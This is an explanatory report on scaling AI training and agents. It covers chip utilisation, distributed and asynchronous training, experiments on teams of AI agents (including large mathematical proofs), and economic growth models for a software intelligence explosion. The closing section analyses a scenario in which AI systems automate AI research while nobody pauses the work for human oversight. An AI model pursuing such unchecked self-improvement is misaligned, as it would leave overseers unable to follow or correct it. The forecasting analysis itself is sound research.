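The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation, the arithmetic the model itself requires as a share of the chips' peak capacity. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google reached 46% with PaLM on 6,144 TPUs in 2022. Ceramic gives about 40% for Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. Small clusters can do better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s.

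Newer chips don't always raise efficiency. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for steady training on Nvidia B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 21%, each B300 did less useful arithmetic per second than each H100 in *Deep Ignorance*, though the models and methods of counting differ. Ceramic notes that utilisation typically drops to about 20% for mixtures of experts trained with 8-bit numbers, partly because 8-bit arithmetic doubles the theoretical peak.

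*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) measured what extra chips add by training a model called Internal-2T on up to 12,288 GPUs. When both the chips and the batch were tripled, which matches Gustafson's assumption of a growing job, each chip kept 98.2% of its speed. When the chips were doubled and the batch stayed the same, which matches Amdahl's assumption of a fixed job, each chip kept 91.7%, so updates finished 1.83 times as fast. These speeds measure how quickly the system processed text, not how much the model learned. The largest batch held about 100 million tokens, nearly three times the critical size that Zhang and colleagues' rule gives for 15 trillion tokens of text, so a real run might learn less from each token.

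Clusters of at least 100,000 chips often span several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's network for training Llama 4. A message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone as it does to travel within one rack, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Meta's scheduler therefore assigns the parts of a job that exchange data most often to nearby chips. New communication software cut the time per update by up to 12% and the startup time of runs on 96,000 GPUs by a factor of up to 11.

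The lowest published utilisation is about 11%, across some 500,000 GPUs at Elon Musk's company xAI, according to an internal memo reported in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. This covers all the company's GPUs, including those idle between experiments, so it doesn't show how efficient a single large run would be. A researcher at a rival told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40%. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it connected its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites.

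Large clusters also break down more often, and in ordinary training a single failure stops every chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 54 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to software bugs, 12.9% of the total. That implies about 420 unexpected interruptions in all, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, training on a million GPUs would be interrupted every three minutes.

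### Training across distant sites

A company can train one model at several sites by ordinary data parallelism if the links between them are good enough. Epoch AI considers an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joining data centres across the United States. Signal delay around the loop adds 110 milliseconds to each update, but a 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10^31 operations. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. With one 2024 network switch at each site, exchanging the gradients of a 16-trillion-weight model would take about five seconds, which limits the run to 3 × 10^28 operations. Companies can install more switches and fibre, and Epoch AI expects the links available by 2030 to allow runs of between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 operations.

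DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, needs much less bandwidth because the sites communicate less often:

1. All sites start from the same weights, and each makes a number of ordinary updates, H, on its own share of the text.
2. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved.
3. The sites average these movements, and a second optimiser uses the average to adjust the shared weights. All the sites continue from the result.

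This cuts total communication by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in small fragments while training continues, which avoids spikes in traffic. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites communication savings of up to 500 times for models of up to 10 billion weights, but notes that most studies had compared only prediction error, not task performance.

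Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes this wait. A central program merges fragments from whichever groups of chips have sent them, and a group that fails rejoins later. In the simulated clusters, each chip fails about once a year, which is several times Meta's rate. The table shows the share of the chips' time that went into useful updates.

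| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops when a chip fails | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group that can carry on with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Eight independent groups | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Sixteen independent groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

In the first arrangement, 16 times as many chips do only four times as much useful work, but with 16 groups they do almost 14 times as much.

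Quality changed little in Google's tests. A five-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens by eight groups averaged 69.8 on seven text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary data parallelism. On vision benchmarks, it scored 58.8 versus 58.7. A mixture of experts with 2.8 billion active weights scored 67.9 on text, versus 68.4. Douillard and colleagues attributed such differences to noise.

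Avoiding waits altogether harmed the model. When training used a mix of two generations of chips, making every group wait for the slowest left the chips idle 16% of the time. Merging each group's results as soon as they arrived removed the idle time, but lowered the text score from 54.4 to 51.4 and the vision score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for late groups raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and still kept the chips busy.

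The largest dense model in these comparisons had only nine billion weights. The method may work on bigger ones, since *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that earlier work by Charles and colleagues found it more effective as models grew. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 107-billion-weight model in *DiLoCoX* over links of one gigabit a second, about the speed of a good home connection. They report a negligible loss of quality and a speed 357 times that of plain all-reduce. But plain all-reduce would be impractical on such links, since sending every 16-bit gradient once would take almost half an hour per update.

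DiLoCo reduces communication between sites but not the number of sequential updates. If eight sites split the original batch, each must still make as many updates in sequence as a single cluster would. They can make fewer only by enlarging the combined batch, so the reduction depends on how large a batch can usefully be.

### Waiting for attempts in reinforcement learning

In the training described so far, the model learns from existing text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, software scores the attempts, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts should come from the current model or a recent version of it, so the chips have to generate new ones throughout training. The decoding speed of each copy therefore affects how fast the model can learn.

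*DORA* (2026) reports that generating attempts takes 50 to 80% of the time for each update. Much of that time is spent waiting for a few slow attempts after the rest have finished. *Seer* (2025) found that this last phase can take nearly half of the generation time. Some systems start more attempts than they need and drop the slowest, but long attempts can be the most useful for teaching complex reasoning.

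In synchronous training, each update can start only after every attempt in its batch has finished. A thousand updates therefore take at least a thousand times as long as the longest attempt in a typical batch. More chips can run more attempts in parallel, which makes each update more accurate, but they don't shorten the longest attempt.

Asynchronous training keeps updating the model while long attempts continue, so by the time an attempt finishes, the version that started it is several updates old. If attempts may be at most three versions old, the system can make about three updates during the longest attempt.

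| Longest attempt | 1,000 updates, synchronous | 1,000 updates, attempts up to three versions old |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 11 months |

Three versions is a realistic figure. In *Laminar* (2025), an asynchronous system with no fixed limit, attempts were typically less than three versions old when they finished. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that attempts can age further while waiting for the trainer to use them. It also warns that processing more attempts doesn't necessarily make the model improve faster, because old attempts show how an earlier version behaved. Filtering attempts by age improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks and kept the time savings of asynchronous training.

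According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large systems for reinforcement learning on language models are still synchronous. *Seer* says many developers prefer synchronous training because models learn more reliably with it. Instead of switching to asynchronous training, it proposes shortening the last phase with speculative decoding. Speculative decoding suits that phase because few attempts are still running, but the draft model has to keep up with a large model that changes at every update.

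Faster decoding could shorten training that consists mostly of reasoning. An attempt of 30,000 tokens takes ten minutes at 50 tokens a second and 40 seconds at 750, which would cut the minimum time for a thousand synchronous updates from a week to 11 hours. Faster decoding would save a much smaller share of the time on an attempt that spends most of a day running programs or waiting for an experiment, and companies need such attempts to train a model for long research tasks.

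## What larger teams of AI agents achieve

Many copies of a model can work on one problem in two ways. They can attempt it separately, with a checker to pick the best answer, or they can divide the work as a team and exchange results. Most experiments compare a single agent with a team of fewer than ten, but a few AI companies have run teams of a hundred to ten thousand.

### Independent attempts and a checker

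Making many independent attempts is also called repeated sampling. If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^k.

A correct answer among a thousand wrong ones is useful only if something can pick it out. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

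p ÷ (p + (1−p)f).

The last column of the table assumes that the checker passes 1% of wrong answers.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 9% |

The number of attempts does not appear in the second formula because extra attempts increase correct answers and convincing wrong ones by the same proportion. So on very hard problems, most of the answers that even a good checker passes are wrong.

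Repeated sampling therefore works best when checking is exact. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, comes with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Anyone can also time code to see whether it runs faster. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they catch only the faults someone thought to test for. When no check exists, the copies can vote, but the most common answer may be wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among enough copies will almost always choose the wrong one.

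Independent attempts have done fairly well even on tasks whose results can't be checked exactly. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) had eight agents attempt each task separately, then used a selector to choose among the results. Across 12 benchmarks, this scored about as well on average as one agent thinking for longer with a matching number of tokens. The separate attempts took roughly 60% as long, so the extra copies mainly saved time.

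### Copies that make the same mistakes

The first formula assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model share weights and so have the same gaps in their knowledge. Randomness in choosing tokens makes their reasoning differ, though not always enough to matter. A real model that solves half of a set of problems on the first try falls somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, the model has a 50% chance on every problem, so ten attempts solve 99.9% of them. At the other, it always solves the same half and always fails on the rest, so ten attempts still solve only 50%.

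Statistics gives a simple rule for cases where copies average their estimates, as in forecasting. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (rho), the average of n copies is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth 5.3 independent estimates and a thousand are worth 9.9. Even a million copies are worth no more than ten.

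Communication can make the copies more alike. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of this problem. Yang and colleagues found that teams of identical agents stop improving as their outputs become correlated, and Wynn and colleagues found that agents in a debate can adopt a majority view that is wrong. Ann and colleagues report that agents' proposals become more similar as soon as they read one another's full solutions. Since all the copies have the same weights, a team can counter this by giving its members different information or roles.

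### Teams and single agents on the same budget

The broadest comparison of teams with single agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. A single agent and a team had the same maximum number of steps in total, so each member of a team could take fewer. The researchers tested four kinds of team:

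- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also send one another some messages.

The table shows how the worst and best teams scored on each benchmark relative to a single agent.

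| Benchmark | Type of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial research | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

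On Finance-Agent, the centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. A single agent searched source types one at a time and ran out of steps before covering enough of them, while team members could search different types in parallel.

PlanCraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Messages between the agents used up steps that a single agent would have spent on the task.

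Independent teams did worst on PlanCraft and BrowseComp-Plus, but this is weak evidence about repeated sampling, because nothing in those teams chose the best answer. Central checking limited the damage from mistakes. By one measure, based on the extra work that coordination failures caused, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, so the 17.2 figure doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

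Coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid ones. Adding agents tended to lower scores once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from these patterns correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench used just 20 tasks per combination, so the small differences on them may be due to chance. All the AI models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

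### Paying more for a team

A company with spare chips may care more about whether a larger budget produces a better result than about comparisons at equal budgets. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each build 50 web applications from written specifications, both as a single agent and as a team. The team's lead agent could use up to five helpers at once. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting. Each table cell gives the single agent's result, then the team's.

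| Model and effort | Score | Cost per application | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Raising a single Sol agent's effort to the maximum improved its score by more than that, but the agent then cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long.

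At maximum effort, Sol's team finished 1.4 times as fast as its single agent. By Amdahl's law, five workers would get that speedup if only about 35% of the job could be divided among them. Opus's teams were slower than its single agents because the lead usually wrote a plan for how the parts would fit together and then sent out builders and testers in one wave after another.

Most of the extra cost came from rereading context. Each helper has its own, containing the specification and its work so far, and the model has to process it again at every call. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Vals AI ran each arrangement only once, on a single benchmark.

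Extra tokens can also explain gains that seem to come from teamwork. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a team of agents scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while the best single agent scored 83.7%. Readers can't tell from those two scores alone how much of the difference came from teamwork and how much from extra computation. Zarov and colleagues note that Anthropic attributed most of the gain from an earlier team of research agents to the additional tokens.

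Token counts alone can't identify the best team size either. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave software tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of around eight, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size. If a larger team produces the same program, it therefore uses more tokens to do so, even when its average per agent is lower.

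### Training a model to work in a team

Most of these teams used models trained mainly to work alone. Zarov and colleagues instead trained a model with 120 billion weights to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The copies share files and a message board. They all receive the same reward, based on the organisation's result, and a time limit gives them an incentive to work in parallel.

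On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, organisations with up to eight specialists scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. They did better than the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. However, the organisations had more tokens in these comparisons, and a single agent allowed to write as many recovered about four-fifths of the gain. The organisations' main advantage was speed, since nine agents reached similar scores in about a third of the calculated time that one agent needed.

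The gains were largest on office and research work that the agents could divide, and there were none on the coding benchmarks. Training probably also mattered, because the same arrangement lowered each of two other models' scores on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model to work alone with the same amount of computation, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning teamwork.

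During training, the organisations planned to split the building work less often. The share of their opening plans that gave different components to different agents fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which separate agents built, tested and reviewed the work rose from 22% to 49%. Having one agent do most of the building avoids many problems of fitting parts together, and the others can still look for mistakes in parallel.

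On EdgeBench, a set of long tasks, organisations of agents started more slowly than a single agent because they first had to hire and plan. Those with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours of calculated time and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test. The time a team spends on setup matters less on a long job, as Gustafson argued for parallel computers.

### Parallel research

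Improving a program by repeated experiment is closer to AI research than most of these tasks are. Tan and colleagues compared one agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that communicated. Total spending was the same for all three setups. Members of the team could see each other's programs and scores before each new attempt. Three times during the run, the team discarded its notes and conversations and restarted from its best program. The table gives averages over three runs.

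| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Algorithm problem Frontier-CS Q171 (points, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Program for a simulated chip (clock cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| nanochat-autoresearch (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

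Four separate agents beat one on three of the four tasks. The exception is nanochat-autoresearch, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model in a five-minute run. This task most resembles the work of an AI laboratory.

Part of the advantage of separate agents came from avoiding bad luck. In the programming contest, single-agent runs varied widely, and the best of the three scored 961,000, almost exactly the average for four separate agents. Single agents also wasted much of their budget; on the chip task, 70% of their turns produced no new program to test. Dividing the money among four agents did little harm because a single agent would have used most of it poorly.

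All the arrangements slowed down as the agents' histories grew. In the programming contest, the size of a typical edit by a team member fell from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart, and its reasoning from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. To test whether restarting helped, Tan and colleagues took runs that had stalled and let each agent make 30 more attempts:

| Arrangement | Gain if it continued | Gain if it restarted | Cost of the restarted run |
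|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $15.32 |

The first table compares a team that restarts with a single agent that doesn't. Restarting helped a single agent too, so this comparison overstates the benefit of teamwork. In the second table, the restarted team gained about twice as much as the restarted single agent but cost more than four times as much. The team's gains also varied a lot from run to run.

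*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents doing research should share what they learn. Groups of four agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on GPUs. The agents in a group either worked independently, shared experience, or shared experience while following different research approaches. Every agent worked on the whole task, even when it had a specialised role.

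The groups used GPT-6 Astra or the older GPT-5.6 Luna. With Astra, sharing alone produced faster kernels than independent work on all four tasks. With Luna, it did so on only one of the three tasks the model could solve, and on one of the others the kernel took 31% longer to run than the one from independent work. Sharing combined with roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven cases, with running times 1.9 to 27.5% shorter than those from independent agents.

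When one agent shares an unexplained failure, the whole group can end up pursuing the same uncertain diagnosis. In this system, the leader could therefore pass an unresolved problem to only one other agent, while findings with supporting evidence could go to any agent that might need them. The results suggest that these rules and roles can keep shared information from leading all the agents to pursue the same idea. But Zhou and colleagues did not test the rules and roles separately, match the computation used by the three arrangements, or measure how much results would vary across repeated runs.

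They also compared their full system with a single agent. The single agent had one hour per kernel, while each member of the team had its own hour. With Astra, the average speed-up over the original kernels rose from 6.3 to 8.6 times. That is useful if chips are plentiful and time is short, but it doesn't show that a team makes better use of a fixed budget.

### Merging the work

When agents divide a task, they also have to combine the parts. In simulations by Anthropic, agents wrote computer games in a shared codebase. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, and the share fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Only agents running the newer Sonnet 5 both kept merging most of their changes and shared code directly. The finished games were poor, with confusing controls and a pace unsuited to human players, so a high merge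 rate didn't guarantee a good product.

Agents can also duplicate one another's work without noticing. Zarov and colleagues describe a project in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The agents claimed tasks from a shared list, but extra agents stopped helping when they all ran into the same large fault. Even when the agents' parts fit together, the whole may be unfinished. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a large group of agents at the software company Cursor built a web browser from scratch, but that it "fell far short of polished software".

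According to Zarov and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's documentation recommends helper agents for work that divides into concrete, independent parts and warns against them when agents must keep changing the same data. The experiments broadly support that advice. Searching many documents, trying unrelated ideas and reviewing finished work divide well among agents, but short chains of dependent steps and programs whose parts all affect one another do not.

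Formal mathematics is unusually easy to divide among agents for such a difficult subject. A lead agent can break a theorem into lemmas, which are smaller results with exact statements. One agent can then use a lemma while another is still proving it, and the proof assistant Lean can check each piece separately. Choosing useful lemmas is harder to divide, and a lemma that turns out to be false can undo all the work that relies on it.

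### Teams of a hundred or more

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes one of the few tests that vary the size of a large team. According to Zarov and colleagues' summary, Anthropic gave teams of 1 to 100 agents tasks lasting 24 hours. Scores rose with team size, but by less and less. On tasks in Lean, about a dozen members of a hundred-agent team became intermediate leaders between the main lead and the rest, although they had only messaging tools and nobody had imposed that structure. On a task about building a knowledge base, no intermediate leaders emerged.

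In September 2026, a larger team of dozens of agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 then reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. The comparison doesn't show what the extra agents contributed, because the model and tools changed as well.

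The largest team to solve a famous problem worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether a smooth flow could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

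OpenAI's staff guided the search throughout. They told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups, including to the group that succeeded.

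The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have averaged 41 tokens a second, close to the standard speed of commercial models. One copy at that speed would need a century to write as much, and even one running at 750 tokens a second would need more than five years. A single agent might have found the proof in less time, since many of the tokens must have gone on failed approaches and repeated work.

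The agents communicated little, sending 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so even if each message had gone to a different pair, only about 5% of pairs would have communicated. The group therefore avoided most of the pairwise communication that makes output fall under the Universal Scalability Law.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At the same prices, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. That fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave as the cost in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), although the internal model's real running cost could be quite different.

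The result shows that thousands of agents can take part in solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. It doesn't show how much their number contributed, because the model was also new and stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and staff chose the direction of the work. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents will dramatically increase capability.

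Zarov and colleagues, citing Patel, report that OpenAI attempted no single-agent run. Comparing one agent with the full team at equal numbers of tokens, as researchers have done for small teams, would be impractical because one agent would need a century to write them. Even a team of 100 would need a year. OpenAI could instead run 10,000 agents with the same model, prompts and budget but no way to exchange messages, which would at least separate the value of working together from the value of making many attempts.

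## How much more research a larger population of AI researchers yields

Forecasting a takeoff requires a rule for how much research thousands or millions of AI researchers would do, and the experiments on agent teams are too small and too short to provide one. Most forecasters borrow a rule from economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research drives technology, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces several recent models of AI progress back to it.

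### The growth model

Applied to AI, the model is

pace of progress = constant × R^λ ÷ S^β.

S is the quality of AI software, the pace is its growth rate, and R is the research input. The exponent λ (lambda) is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate some work and spend time coordinating when more of them work at once. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as software improves.

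With λ = 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress four times as fast, and making progress ten times as fast requires 46 times as many researchers. With β = 0.25, each doubling of software quality slows further progress by 16% unless the research input grows. Forecasters often call λ the parallelisation penalty, although a lower value means a heavier penalty and a value of 1 means none.

Unlike Amdahl's law, this rule sets no upper limit on the speed-up. With λ = 0.6, about 150 workers give a speed-up of 20, and a million give about 4,000.

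### AI that improves its own software

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the model to estimate how much AI research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. It builds on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. In the scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Nobody pauses the work to let people catch up, and all further progress comes from software.

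Research input combines cognitive labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α).

Davidson and Houlden set α, labour's share, at 0.5. If C stays constant, the pace is proportional to L^p, where p = λα. Their median values give p = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so doubling the labour raises the pace by only 23%.

Better software then adds labour. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. Each doubling therefore raises the pace by 23% through extra labour and lowers it by 16% because ideas get harder to find, for a net gain of about 3.5%. Progress accelerates whenever the first effect is larger, which happens if

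r = p ÷ β

is greater than 1. The median value of r is 1.2, and it took some guesswork to reach. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's initial training. They cut it to 3 and then to 1.7 because the stock of chips would no longer grow, and finally to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Every one of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

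Software can't improve forever, so the model also limits it to somewhere between 6 and 16 powers of ten above its starting point. As software approaches this limit, r falls steadily to zero.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly chosen values. The initial speed-up from replacing the researchers ranged from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The table shows how often a given amount of progress, measured at recent rates, occurred within a short period.

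| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

These are years of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and chips have recently contributed equally, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. They warn readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

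In a single run with all parameters at their median values, nearly all of the gain comes from the initial jump in the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The pace then rises by only another 16% or so before r drops below 1 and progress starts to slow. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, equal to a little over three years of overall progress. The result therefore depends heavily on how much faster research goes when labour suddenly increases 900-fold.

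Davidson and Houlden also tested whether having to train each new generation from scratch would slow progress. In this variant, training has to take half as long each time the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of software. The results hardly change. The chance of three or more years of progress within a year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten or more is 19% with retraining and 17% without. Retraining makes progress speed up more slowly but also slow down more gradually, because the company can let training take longer again as progress slows. The variant assumes that better software can keep halving the training time. This assumption may fail if a model has to learn from attempts that wait on slow programs or real experiments.

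A second variant starts before full automation and lets the speed-up build over five years. It gives a 32% chance of ten or more years of progress within one year. Davidson and Houlden think the chance is higher because the variant starts with a larger r and leaves software more room to improve.

### Thirty copies, each thirty times as fast

Thirty copies thinking 30 times as fast do as much thinking as 900 people, but they may not do as much research. If λ penalises the whole increase as though it were 900 people working side by side, labour input rises by

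900^0.6 = 59 times.

A fast researcher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone to use its extra speed, though. If the speed counts in full and λ penalises only the copies, labour input rises by

30 × 30^0.6 = 231 times.

If computing power for experiments stays fixed and labour's share is 0.5, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour input. Progress is then about 8 times as fast in the first case and 15 times as fast in the second. The next table repeats both calculations for other values of λ.

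| λ | Pace if λ applies to all 900 | Pace if λ applies only to copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 times | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 8 times | 15 times |
| 0.8 | 15 times | 21 times |
| 1 | 30 times | 30 times |

Davidson and Houlden do the second calculation themselves and get 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave them estimates of 10 to 28. They chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements. Counting speed in full is also generous, because it assumes that fast researchers never wait for anything slower than themselves.

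The value of λ also affects whether a company should use its chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. The next table compares the slow and fast extremes in Dean's forecast for AI 2027 with the mixture Dean expects for early 2027, all on a thousand chips. Labour input is the speed multiplied by the number of copies raised to the power λ, and the table shows it relative to the slowest arrangement.

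| Arrangement | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 copies at 45 tokens/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75,000 copies at 230 tokens/s | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens/s | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The middle arrangement is the best or nearly the best in every column. Running copies as fast as possible is worthwhile only if λ is low. Dean leaves out delays between chips, which would make the results in the bottom row worse.

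### Why λ is hard to measure

Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that they are "not aware of good evidence" about the value of λ. Earlier forecasts were also sensitive to it. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a comment on Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, reports that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by about five years with the model's best-guess settings and by two years with its aggressive ones.

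Part of the difficulty is that researchers usually know only the average growth rates of research input and software quality. If both have grown steadily, the growth model implies

λ ÷ β = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research input.

The data therefore determine only the ratio of λ to β, which equals r when research input grows in step with software. For example, a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.43 fits the same growth rates as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01.

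Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research input. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. For language models, the 90% range was about 1.1 to 3.2. Counting a field's papers misses ideas from other fields. Current language models, for instance, use a type of connection between layers inspired by work on computer vision.

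Ho and Whitfill also note that existing estimates put λ itself above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. They call this unrealistic but hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

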